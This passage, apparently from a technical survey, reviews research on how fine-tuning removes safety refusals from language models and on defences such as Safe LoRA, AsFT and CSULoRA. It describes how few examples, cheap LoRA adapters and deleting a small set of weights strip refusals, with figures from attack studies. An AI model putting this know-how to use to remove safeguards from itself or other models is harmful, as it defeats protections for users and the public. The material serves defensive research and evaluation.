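Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, tested benign fine-tuning on a larger scale, with the methods people use in practice. Of the 49,982 adapter configurations they collected from Hugging Face, 48,007 used LoRA. They then trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two cleaned conversation datasets, using LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning that produces the artificial tokens with a small extra network. After they discarded models that crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, 235 remained.

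The share of safe answers to the same 330 instructions fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect differed by method. The typical model became slightly safer with LoRA and IA3, while the two methods that train artificial tokens tended to make models less safe, and their results varied much more. The standard deviation of the change was 10.88 points for P-tuning and 3.08 for IA3.

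The choice of base model mattered too. Only Google's Gemma lost a significant amount of safety, and Alibaba's Qwen became safer on average. Mistral 7B varied most, but its developer had released it without any specific safety training. It gave safe answers to only 55% of the instructions before fine-tuning, so its score could fall less and rise more than a safer model's.

Averages can also hide differences between categories. Taraghi and colleagues found significant declines in safety for fraud, privacy violations, adult content and child abuse content, but an improvement for malware. The 2023 experiments had found both fraud and malware unusually vulnerable to benign fine-tuning, so the two sets of results agree only on fraud.

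The results may have been mild partly because the training was gentle. Most of the runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA, and the LoRA adapters had a rank of only 4. However, some runs used a rate fifty times higher, and Taraghi and colleagues found that this made little difference to safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five benign datasets in 80 LoRA runs and measured harmfulness after every pass over the data. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. Harmfulness usually rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. In both 8-billion-parameter models, it ended close to where it had started. Llama 3.2 1B was the exception and became more harmful on average.

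Accuracy on the training task generally kept rising as refusals recovered, so someone who picks the most accurate version will tend to pick a late one, after much of the harm has receded. A researcher who tests after a single pass through the training data could measure the problem near its peak. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why refusals recover.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifier judged harmful. For each model, it covers the version that was most accurate on the four datasets with checkable answers.

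| Model | Before fine-tuning | School mathematics | Science questions with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The figures rose in 11 of the 16 cases, usually by a few points, and fell in the other five. Two stand out, 48.7% and 35.8%, both for Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions. The researchers read answers from such models and found that many were a single letter. The models had learned the answer format so thoroughly that they used it for harmful requests too. Llama Guard often labelled the letter unsafe, but replying "C" to a request for help with a crime is harmless and shows a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

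Incoherent answers explain only some of the discrepancies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a second judge, which checks only whether a model complied with a request. It classified more answers as compliant than Llama Guard classified as harmful, because a model can respond to a harmful question with a warning or harmless general information. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on Alpaca, harm fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose. The choice of questions also mattered. After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer than the original on one collection of harmful questions and less safe on another. The researchers recommend reporting a measure of coherence with every safety score. They used perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability.

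Benign fine-tuning cannot be assumed to be safe. One explanation for the loss of safety is that a few examples in a harmless dataset happen to push the weights against the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) therefore used the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with that training. Full fine-tuning on these examples did less damage than fine-tuning on a random selection, but the models still gave harmful answers to more than 52% of test requests, whichever form of safety training they had received. Filtering out the worst examples would not have kept these models safe.

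*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tests whether the loss of safety comes from the content of the data or from the training process itself. The researchers had a model answer the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than it did after training on the original answers. With Dolly, the model became slightly safer after one pass through the data, but ended a little less safe than it began. More training steps are therefore not enough to cause a large loss of safety unless the answers differ from what the model would have written.

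The breadth of the fine-tuning task may explain some of the disagreement between studies about how much harmless data weakens refusals. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model a broad style of answering, which applies to harmful requests as easily as to harmless ones. A narrower task may leave refusals almost untouched. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on film reviews alone, its harmfulness score hardly changed, even after many steps. But the studies also differ in models, judges and training settings, and nobody has varied all of these together. For now, someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can't predict the effect on its refusals and has to test the result.

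### Refusals depend on the first few words

In their 2024 paper on the role of opening apologies, Qi and colleagues also measured how far into an answer the influence of safety training extends. They took harmful answers and compared, token by token, the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

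Here *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities the two models assign to *v* as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it almost as the base model would have.

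Harmful fine-tuning acts on the same few tokens. A model turns a raw score for each possible token into a probability. If the desired token has probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1. This is almost −1 for a token with a probability of 0.001, but only −0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. Safety training has made the opening of a compliant answer very improbable, so the gradient is largest there. The model already predicts the later tokens fairly well, so they need little correction.

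Qi and colleagues tracked the changes in Llama 2 7B as they fully fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The loss, the gradient and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the start of the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

This may also explain why so few examples affect requests of every kind. A model refuses very different requests with nearly the same words, so a change that makes those words less likely applies to all of them. The ten examples that encouraged obedience fit this explanation, since they trained the model to begin with an agreeable phrase and contained no harmful answers. The experiment with self-written answers fits too, since a model already gives its own answers a high probability and training on them therefore produces small gradients.

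Shallow safety training explains the effects of benign fine-tuning less well. Qi and colleagues consider it a likely cause of the loss of refusals here too, because helpful answers also begin without an apology. But their step-by-step measurements used harmful data, and the explanation doesn't predict the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed in later passes.

Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a version that presents the material in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary training between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer. The models trained in stages also resisted better when someone supplied the opening of a harmful answer. That is an easier test than fine-tuning,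 which can change the weights that produce the resistance.

### Refusals depend on a small part of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama 2 that refusals need and other abilities don't. For every weight W*ᵢⱼ*, they estimated how much the loss L would change if they set that weight to zero:

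importance of W*ᵢⱼ* = average of | W*ᵢⱼ* · ∂L/∂W*ᵢⱼ* |

They calculated this once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary requests with helpful answers. A weight that scores high on both may be needed to understand requests at all, so deleting it could damage the whole model. They therefore selected only the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers, which were about 3% of the model.

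A second method looked for directions in a layer's output. Wei and colleagues recorded the output of each weight matrix W on both kinds of data and found the directions that accounted for most of it. They then calculated

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Πˢ keeps only the directions that matter most for refusals, and I − Πᵘ removes those that matter most for ordinary answers. What remains is the part of the matrix that serves refusals alone. It came to about 2.5% of the ranks. When the researchers removed either the isolated weights or the isolated directions, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from zero to over 90%, with only a mild loss on six general tests. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so some of those answers may have been useless.

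Wei and colleagues point out that a LoRA adapter could carry out exactly this removal, because ΔW has a low rank. The adapter would have to be fairly large, since 2.5% of the ranks in a matrix of rank 4,096 is about 100, while many adapters have a rank of 8 or 16. An adapter that small can't cancel the whole region, so it must suppress refusals in a way that needs fewer ranks.

Wei and colleagues also froze the safety-critical weights, which should prevent harmful fine-tuning if it works by overwriting them. The model still withstood only minor fine-tuning. They think fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. The small size of the safety-critical region shows that refusals are easy to separate from a model's other abilities, which helps explain why a model can lose its refusals and keep those abilities. It doesn't show where fine-tuning acts, so a defence that protects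 a fixed set of weights can fail.

### Drift in the model's internal representations

Huang and colleagues tracked what happens inside a model as the share of harmful training data grows. They began with the base version of Llama 2 7B and did the safety training themselves, so they had the exact safety training examples. They then trained the model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews, and varied the proportion that were harmful.

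Their first measure was the alignment loss, the model's loss on the original safety examples. It rose with the share of harmful data, so the fine-tuned model assigned a lower probability to the refusals it had learned. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model with no safety training. Its alignment loss started high and stayed about the same.

The other measure was embedding drift. For a safety example *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the outputs of the model's attention layers. The drift is the straight-line distance between these outputs before and after fine-tuning:

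drift(*x*) = ‖ h_after(*x*) − h_before(*x*) ‖

Drift also grew with the proportion of harmful data. At high proportions, the activations for different safety examples moved in a common direction, as one would expect if fine-tuning makes one general change to how the model handles harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues consider drift a plausible cause of lost refusals, but they showed only that drift and lost refusals rise together. The model without safety training also drifted, though less, and it had no refusals to lose. Any useful fine-tuning has to change activations somewhere, so a defence that limits drift may protect refusals but could also make it harder for the model to learn what the customer wants.

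As training on harmful data went on, the loss on harmful answers also fell, both for examples in the training set and for harmful examples the model had never seen. So the model was becoming less likely to refuse and more likely to produce harmful answers in general. Training on film reviews alone slightly raised the loss on harmful answers.

It isn't clear how far fine-tuning teaches the model new behaviour rather than restoring earlier behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes an explanation called elasticity, in which a model quickly reverts towards its pre-trained behaviour when later training disturbs it, because pre-training uses vastly more data than safety training. Restoring harmful answers would then take little fine-tuning, because the model never lost the ability to write them. This explanation is compatible with the findings about first tokens and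 small regions of weights, which describe where the change happens.

### Is LoRA itself the danger?

In the best direct comparison from 2023, Qi and colleagues applied full fine-tuning and three parameter-efficient methods to Llama 2 7B. The three methods were LoRA, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter, which is another small trained add-on. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst harmfulness rating, which was at most 0.3% before training.

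| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 80.0 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 42.4 |
| 10 examples encouraging obedience | 72.1 | 67.3 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Alpaca (benign) | 16.1 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 24.8 |

For deliberate attacks, LoRA was about as effective as full fine-tuning, and the smaller add-ons were less effective. The researchers searched for good settings for each parameter-efficient method, as an attacker would, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

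LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on benign data, at 25.2% against 16.1%, but most of the gap seems to come from batch size, although the learning rates also differed. The LoRA run used batches of 16 examples, while the full fine-tuning run used batches of 128. When Qi and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with batches of 16 in a separate test of training settings, they got 23.6%.

The remaining evidence is mixed. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on LLaVA, a family of models that take images as well as text. The LoRA versions gave more harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones trained on the same data, which turned out to include some harmful examples. After the researchers removed these examples and retrained the models, the two methods were about equal. They attribute the earlier difference to LoRA learning more readily from a small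 number of examples, including bad ones.

Full fine-tuning also produced some of the most severe losses of refusals. Yang and colleagues used it to reach violation rates of 98% or more, and the models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that lost their refusals after 100 harmless examples were also fully fine-tuned. No one has shown that choosing full fine-tuning over LoRA would keep a model safe.

The choice among parameter-efficient methods matters more, but its effect depends on the data. Methods that train artificial tokens did worst in Taraghi and colleagues' tests on benign data. Prefix tuning, which is closely related to them, was the least effective of the four methods in the table above with harmful data. A company that fine-tunes on clean data has some reason to prefer LoRA or IA3. An attacker would also prefer LoRA, so this recommendation does not protect against misuse.

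LoRA can also add refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), researchers used it to train reasoning models on harmful questions paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning on such data tends to make these models worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax, but LoRA avoided it. A low-rank change is evidently enough to add refusals as well as remove them, depending on the training data.

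Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA reduce the hardware an attacker needs. Yang and colleagues ran their full fine-tuning on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. They stopped at 13 billion parameters and left the largest Llama 2 model for later work, citing hardware limits. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned that model in the same month on a single GPU. The difference matters much less for small models, since full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only about an hour of GPU time. LoRA therefore adds more to the risk as models get larger, and the largest models are generally the most capable.

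Adapters also make the result easier to share. *Badllama 3* reports that an adapter that removes Llama 3's safeguards takes up less than 100 MB, under a thousandth the size of the full 70B model. People also share complete models without safeguards, so distribution doesn't depend on adapters.

An attacker who uses a hosted service doesn't benefit much from either advantage, because the provider does the training and keeps the resulting model. Ten examples and twenty cents were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals because the service was cheap and its screening was weak.

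Lermen and colleagues proposed a modest goal for future defences of open-weight models, which is to guarantee that a model resists LoRA up to a certain rank. This guarantee would be most useful for very large models, where full fine-tuning is still expensive. For a 7B model, an attacker could switch to full fine-tuning at little extra cost.

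## How the number of proposed defences grew

When Lermen and colleagues set that goal in October 2023, only a handful of defences against harmful fine-tuning existed. Two years later there were about a hundred. The fullest record is *awesome_LLM-harmful-fine-tuning-papers*, a public list that Huang and colleagues keep on GitHub under the account name git-disl. In late 2025 it had 107 entries for defences, 35 for attacks, 12 for studies of what happens inside the model and 5 for benchmarks.

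| Year of first appearance | Defences on the list |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 38 |
| 2025, to late November | 64 |

One more entry has no date. The figures are somewhat too high, because at least two papers appear twice and the list uses a broad definition of a defence. It includes Wei and colleagues' study of safety-critical weights, which mainly analyses how refusals work, and conference submissions that reviewers may since have rejected. Fifteen of the 2025 entries are dated 8 October, probably because they were submitted to the same conference.

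By June 2026, the git-disl list had 179 entries of all kinds. If the share of defences was still two thirds, as in late 2025, about 120 of them were defences. Growth may have slowed, or the list may be out of date.

### Two forerunners

The idea of a model that resists misuse predates the attacks of 2023. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so hard that an attacker would do just as well starting from a model with random weights. They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender, which stood in for a harmful use. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the model to make it fail.

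They then attacked the model, choosing the best of 50 combinations of training settings and repeating the search six times. The protected model learned the gender task barely better than a model with random weights. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to protect the model, even though the actual attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes information from a model without simulating an attack, made no difference once fine-tuning began. Henderson and colleagues stressed that this was a small demonstration and that the developer must know the harmful task in advance. Sorting biographies into two groups is also much simpler than writing answers to harmful requests.

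In February 2024, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, found only one earlier defence for attackers who hold the weights, and it was Henderson and colleagues'. They set out four conditions that a successful defence should meet. The first, resistance, depends on the attacker's budget. Let *f*(*t*) be the model's harmfulness after *t* steps of harmful fine-tuning, and φ the highest level the defender will accept:

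strong resistance: *f*(*t*) ≤ φ for every *t*

weak resistance: *f*(*t*) ≤ φ until *t* exceeds what the attacker can afford

The other three conditions are:

- **Stability.** Before any attack, the protected model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original. It should also be no easier to jailbreak.
- **Generalization.** The protection holds for harmful examples that the defender did not use. These may come from the same domain, such as other toxic comments, or from a different one, which is harder.
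- **Trainability.** The protected model can still learn a harmless task about as well as the original, in about as many steps.

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But they expect that people who want to fine-tune such a model for harmless purposes would feel pressure to undo the protection.

Their demonstration shows why one condition is not enough. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful questions and to give harmful answers a low probability, then fine-tuned it on 300 harmful examples. After 75 steps, its average harmfulness was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. But by then its sample answers were strings of disconnected words, and the model could not learn a harmless task either.

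Huang and colleagues use a shorter list of conditions, with only resistance and stability. They define stability as performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability. A defence can therefore meet both conditions without being tested for its effect on the model's other abilities or against unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### From the first wave to the conferences of 2026

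Six of the defences on the git-disl list appeared in February 2024, four months after the first attacks. A year later, the list had 38 defences, with 8 listed as papers at NeurIPS 2024 and 11 at ICLR 2025, two leading machine learning conferences.

Conferences have continued to accept papers proposing defences. *Panacea* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which repairs a model after fine-tuning, appeared at NeurIPS 2025. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which aims to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, appeared at ACL in July 2026. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a defence built on a temporary LoRA adapter, was among the top 2.2% at ICML 2026.

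The number of methods for hardening a model before release rose similarly. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen in *A Few Steps Further* and dated twelve of them to 2025 or 2026. They mostly used the year of formal publication, which can come well after a paper first appears. Three of the twelve were already public in 2024 by Huang and colleagues' dates, which still leaves nine of the fifteen from 2025 or later.

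### Before, during or after fine-tuning

Researchers usually classify defences by when the defender acts. Li and colleagues group them into those applied before, during and after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues split the first group in two, separating the filtering of pre-training data from changes to safety training. Developers of new defences also use this scheme. *Surgery* (2026), for example, describes its method as one for use during fine-tuning.

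When a defence is applied largely determines who can use it. The table combines this timing with the three arrangements for fine-tuning, and its last row counts 38 defences that Huang and colleagues selected for their survey.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender changes | Pre-training data or safety training | The customer's data or the way the model trains on it | The finished weights or adapter |
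| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider can use it | The provider can use it | The provider can use it |
| Open weights | The developer can use it before release | Works only if the person training the model wants it | Works only if the person holding the model wants it |
| Shared adapters | Hardening the base model may make harmful adapters harder to train | Only the adapter's author can use it | The sharing site or the user can check or repair the adapter |
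| Defences in the survey | 12 | 17 | 9 |

Of the 38 defences, 26 cannot stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it, but they can still help a well-meaning user who fine-tunes an open model and wants to keep its refusals.

Some methods span two periods. Zloczower and colleagues cite Antibody, which changes the safety training and later adjusts how much each customer example counts during fine-tuning. The second part requires a provider that controls the fine-tuning, so an open-weight developer can use only the first. Researchers designed and tested many of the defences applied before fine-tuning for hosted services, although a developer could apply them before releasing weights.

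### The usual experiment

Most papers on hosted fine-tuning use some version of the experiment in which Huang and colleagues measured drift. It has three steps:

1. The researchers start with a 7-billion-parameter model such as Llama 2 7B. They either take a version that already refuses harmful requests or do the safety training themselves. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 safety examples and 50 passes over them.
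2. They play the customer and fine-tune the model with LoRA on about 1,000 examples. Most come from an ordinary task, such as labelling film reviews, and a fraction are harmful. With a fraction of 10%, the model sees 100 harmful examples, in this case 20 times each.
3. They measure the harmfulness score and the accuracy on the task, with and without the defence, and repeat the experiment for other harmful fractions, tasks and rival methods.

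The harmful examples often come from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and harmful answers. Sixteen of the 38 defences in the survey used it. The design of the tests has hardly changed since 2024. In *OASIS*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested their defence on four models, but used the same three tasks as many earlier papers: film reviews, news topics and school mathematics.

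This is a reasonable imitation of a customer with a partly contaminated dataset, but a much weaker imitation of an attacker. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate they had used for safety training, because the model could learn the task at that rate without becoming much more harmful. A provider might well make the same choice, but an attacker who holds the weights would choose whatever rate removed the refusals.

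That person could also train for longer. According to Zloczower and colleagues, evaluations typically fix the attacker's loss, optimizer, amount of data and range of settings in advance. In early 2024, Rosati and colleagues had recommended more demanding tests, in which researchers raise the learning rate from a level too low to teach the model anything to one high enough to ruin it, use as much data and as many passes as possible, and design attacks with full knowledge of the defence.

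Of the 38 defences, 30 were tested with LoRA, 22 of them only with LoRA, so more than half have no results for full fine-tuning. Experiments on 7B models are also weak evidence about the largest open models, where misuse would matter most.

A test of whether a defence generalises is easy when the defender's and attacker's harmful examples come from the same collection, because the topics and style are alike even though researchers keep the individual examples separate. Huang and colleagues describe several methods as relying on this similarity. A real attacker might use an unfamiliar kind of harm or, on a hosted service, encode the examples so that a filter can't recognise them. Huang and colleagues list 31 defences in a table, including only one that its developers tested against encoded data. Developers tested eleven of the 31, including that one, against only harmful data, ten against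 only harmless data, and ten against both.

The ordinary tasks are also narrow. Labelling a film review as positive or negative takes one word, so a defence could make a model much worse at learning without lowering its accuracy on this task. School mathematics is more demanding, but neither task resembles teaching a model a new style of conversation, as a company might try to do. Most defences address supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues consider training on preferred and rejected answers underexplored.

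Small differences in the harmfulness score may not mean much either. Huang and colleagues found that the classifier that comes with BeaverTails missed 7.7% of harmful examples and flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. Many papers use such a classifier to score models' answers. If it makes similar mistakes on those answers, a perfectly safe model would score 3.6% rather than zero.

### Why proposals multiplied

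After the attacks of October 2023, researchers had a clear problem to work on and evidence that people wanted models without refusals. On 19 February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face and found 267 models for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many were for role-play or research, and the team found none explicitly for fraud or other crime.

Huang and colleagues give a second reason for the growth, which is that the first defences were sensitive to fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Researchers responded by trying a wider range of ideas. After OpenAI and Google began to filter uploaded data, researchers studying attacks looked for harmless examples that weaken refusals and for ways to disguise harmful ones, and each new attack left room for another defence.

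The remaining explanations are inferences, because none of these sources gives them as causes of the growth. One is that defences address different situations and rarely compete directly. In the survey's selection, 17 papers start from a base model and 20 from one that already has safety training. Some assume the defender has harmful examples, while others need only refusals. Li and colleagues warn that such differences in assumptions and measures make results hard to compare. A method can therefore be the best in its own setting without replacing the others.

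The lack of a shared benchmark probably also increased the number of proposals, because nobody could rule out the older defences. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, still found no standard way to test resistance to tampering and proposed one. Earlier attempts to create a standard test date from 2024 and 2025, but Huang and colleagues consider them incomplete. After reviewing dozens of defences, Huang and colleagues declined to say which type works best against which attack, because the experiments covered different attacks and used different data. Tang and colleagues report harmfulness scores about 60% lower than those of competing methods, and Wang and colleagues report a reduction of up to 21.2%, but these figures don't establish which defence is better.

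LoRA also made research on defences cheap. Suppose the 1,000 examples average 200 tokens each and the model sees them 20 times. By the earlier arithmetic for an 8B model, fine-tuning a 7B model takes between 15 minutes and an hour on one A100 and costs $0.50 to $2. A paper that compares six methods on three tasks, with five fractions of harmful data, needs 90 such runs, or $45 to $180 in computing. Methods that simulate attacks during safety training cost more, and failed attempts add to the total, but a university group can afford both. Many groups also publish their code, so others can start by modifying a working experiment.

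Some of the increase would have happened anyway because research on language models was growing in general, and the list doesn't show how much came from interest in fine-tuning specifically. Cheap experiments should also have made independent comparisons easier, but in late 2025 the list had only 5 benchmarks for its 107 defences. Comparing other people's methods is slow, and conferences may reward it less than a new method with a good result.

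## Keeping the adapter within safe directions

A LoRA adapter can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. If some directions matter more for safety, a provider could let customers train adapters as usual and control only the changes made in those directions. Several defences do this, either during training or by modifying the finished adapter. They all assume that safe behaviour is located in a particular part of the model, either a safety subspace (a set of directions in the weights or activations) or a group of layers. Wei and colleagues found some support for this idea when they traced refusals to about 3% of Llama 2's weights, but freezing those weights did little to protect the model.

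### Safe LoRA step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a method that needs no data and no extra training. It uses only the weights of two models, the safety-trained chat model and the base model it came from. The customer fine-tunes the chat model with ordinary LoRA, and Safe LoRA then goes through the adapted matrices one at a time. It starts by subtracting the base weights from the chat weights:

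V = W_aligned − W_base

V contains everything that post-training changed in that matrix. Hsu and colleagues treat it as a record of the safety training, although it also includes the training that taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. From V, the method computes

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let ΔW be the adapter's change to the matrix. The product CΔW keeps the part of the change that affects the same outputs as post-training did, and suppresses the rest. Safe LoRA then measures how similar the two versions are:

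s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The similarity *s* is 1 when C doesn't alter the direction of the change, and close to 0 when little of the change lies in the directions that C keeps. If *s* is below a threshold, such as 0.35, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves ΔW unchanged.

Suppose that a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and that post-training changed only the first output. Then V = diag(1, 0), a matrix with 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C is also diag(1, 0). If fine-tuning produces ΔW = diag(0.2, 0.9), then CΔW = diag(0.2, 0) and

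s = 0.2² / (√(0.2² + 0.9²) × 0.2) ≈ 0.22

This is below 0.35, so Safe LoRA discards the 0.9. That number may have been suppressing refusals, or it may have been what the customer wanted the model to learn. The calculation uses neither harmful prompts nor the customer's data, so it doesn't show which.

Hsu and colleagues present C as a fast approximation to an exact projector, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which takes about 250 times as long to compute. But the matrices they adapted in Llama 2 7B are square, so the exact formula reduces to the identity matrix and changes nothing if V has full rank, and is undefined if V has a lower rank, because VᵀV then has no inverse. Their exact version still reduced harmfulness, presumably because inverting VᵀV on a computer introduces large rounding errors.

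Unlike a true projector, C depends on the size of V as well as its directions. Doubling V doubles C. If V were diag(0.1, 0) in the example, the similarity would still be 0.22, but the surviving 0.2 would shrink to 0.02. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the adapter's change, whatever its direction.

In the original tests, Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, which raised average harmfulness from 1.06 to 4.66 on the five-point scale. Applying the projection to every adapted matrix brought it back to 1.06. A conversation score fell from 6.31 to 4.54 out of 10 after fine-tuning and rose to 6.34 after the projection. Since both measures returned to about their original values, the projection may have removed most of the fine-tuning. Removing it is a good result when all the training data is harmful, but the test doesn't show that Safe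 LoRA can separate harmful changes from useful ones.

A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Hsu and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarising conversations. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced the update in 7 of the 64 adapted matrices.

| Llama 2 7B | Summary score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.0% | 3.0% |
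| LoRA, summaries only | 49.6% | 9.7% |
| LoRA, summaries and harmful examples | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA, summaries and harmful examples | 49.8% | 8.8% |

The result was about as good as if the customer had never included the harmful examples. For Llama 3 8B, Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the matrices, and the share of requests the model did not refuse fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Adding a few safe examples to the training data worked slightly better on that model, lowering the share to 8.5%.

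Safe LoRA needs a base model, which some developers don't publish. Hsu and colleagues found that a chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples could take its place with nearly the same results. They also warn that an attacker who knows the method might find a way around it.

### What the later methods change

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the restriction during training. They argue that correcting an adapter afterwards, one matrix at a time, disrupts what it has learned across layers. Their method adds a penalty to the loss:

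loss = task loss + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖

Here C projects onto the alignment direction, which is again the difference between the chat and base weights. I − C keeps everything outside that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-output example, the model could still learn the 0.9 if doing so lowered the task loss by more than the penalty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four tasks, using data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. AsFT reduced the average harmfulness score from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. In the same tests, Safe LoRA had an average harmfulness score of 14.5% and average task performance of 62.2%. AsFT also worked for any λ between 0.1 and 10, so a provider would not need to tune λ carefully.

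The reasoning behind the method is less convincing than these results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe a "narrow safety basin", in which a model can move a long way along the alignment direction and stay safe, but becomes unsafe after a small step in a harmful direction. Llama 2 stayed safe up to a distance of 0.129 in the alignment direction and 0.010 in the harmful one. But they obtained the harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data, so it was bound to be dangerous. They also found that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions, so harmless updates are probably almost perpendicular to the alignment direction too.

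If the alignment direction is a single direction in the space of all weights, as the similarity measurements suggest, practically the whole update lies outside it. AsFT's penalty would then be almost the same as a penalty on the size of the update. A comparison with that simpler penalty would show how much the alignment direction contributes.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, return to correcting the finished adapter, but they shrink the suspicious parts instead of deleting them. They find the main directions of V among both the inputs and the outputs of a matrix, keeping enough to account for 95% of its squared size. This gives two projectors, P_R for inputs and P_L for outputs, which divide the update into four blocks:

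- P_L ΔW P_R, which lies in the aligned directions on both sides
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), aligned only in its outputs
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, aligned only in its inputs
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), aligned in neither

CSULoRA leaves the fully aligned block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + λ), with λ = E / (E_aligned + 0.05 E_total)

where E is the sum of the squared entries in that block. This is the exact solution to a trade-off between staying close to the original update and keeping the less aligned blocks small. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

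In the two-output example, the aligned block contains the 0.2 and the last block contains the 0.9, so λ = 0.81 / (0.04 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 9.8 and γ ≈ 0.09. CSULoRA reduces the 0.9 to 0.08, nearly deleting it. If both entries were 0.2, it would keep about half of the second one. CSULoRA therefore keeps more of the customer's training when more of that training already lies in the directions that post-training used.

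*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), or SPLoRA, removes the adapter from layers where a distance measure indicates that it weakens safety, which also slightly reduces the computation needed to run the model. AlignGuard-LoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues include in their tests, adds penalties during training to limit how far the model drifts from its safety training.

### SaLoRA takes the opposite approach

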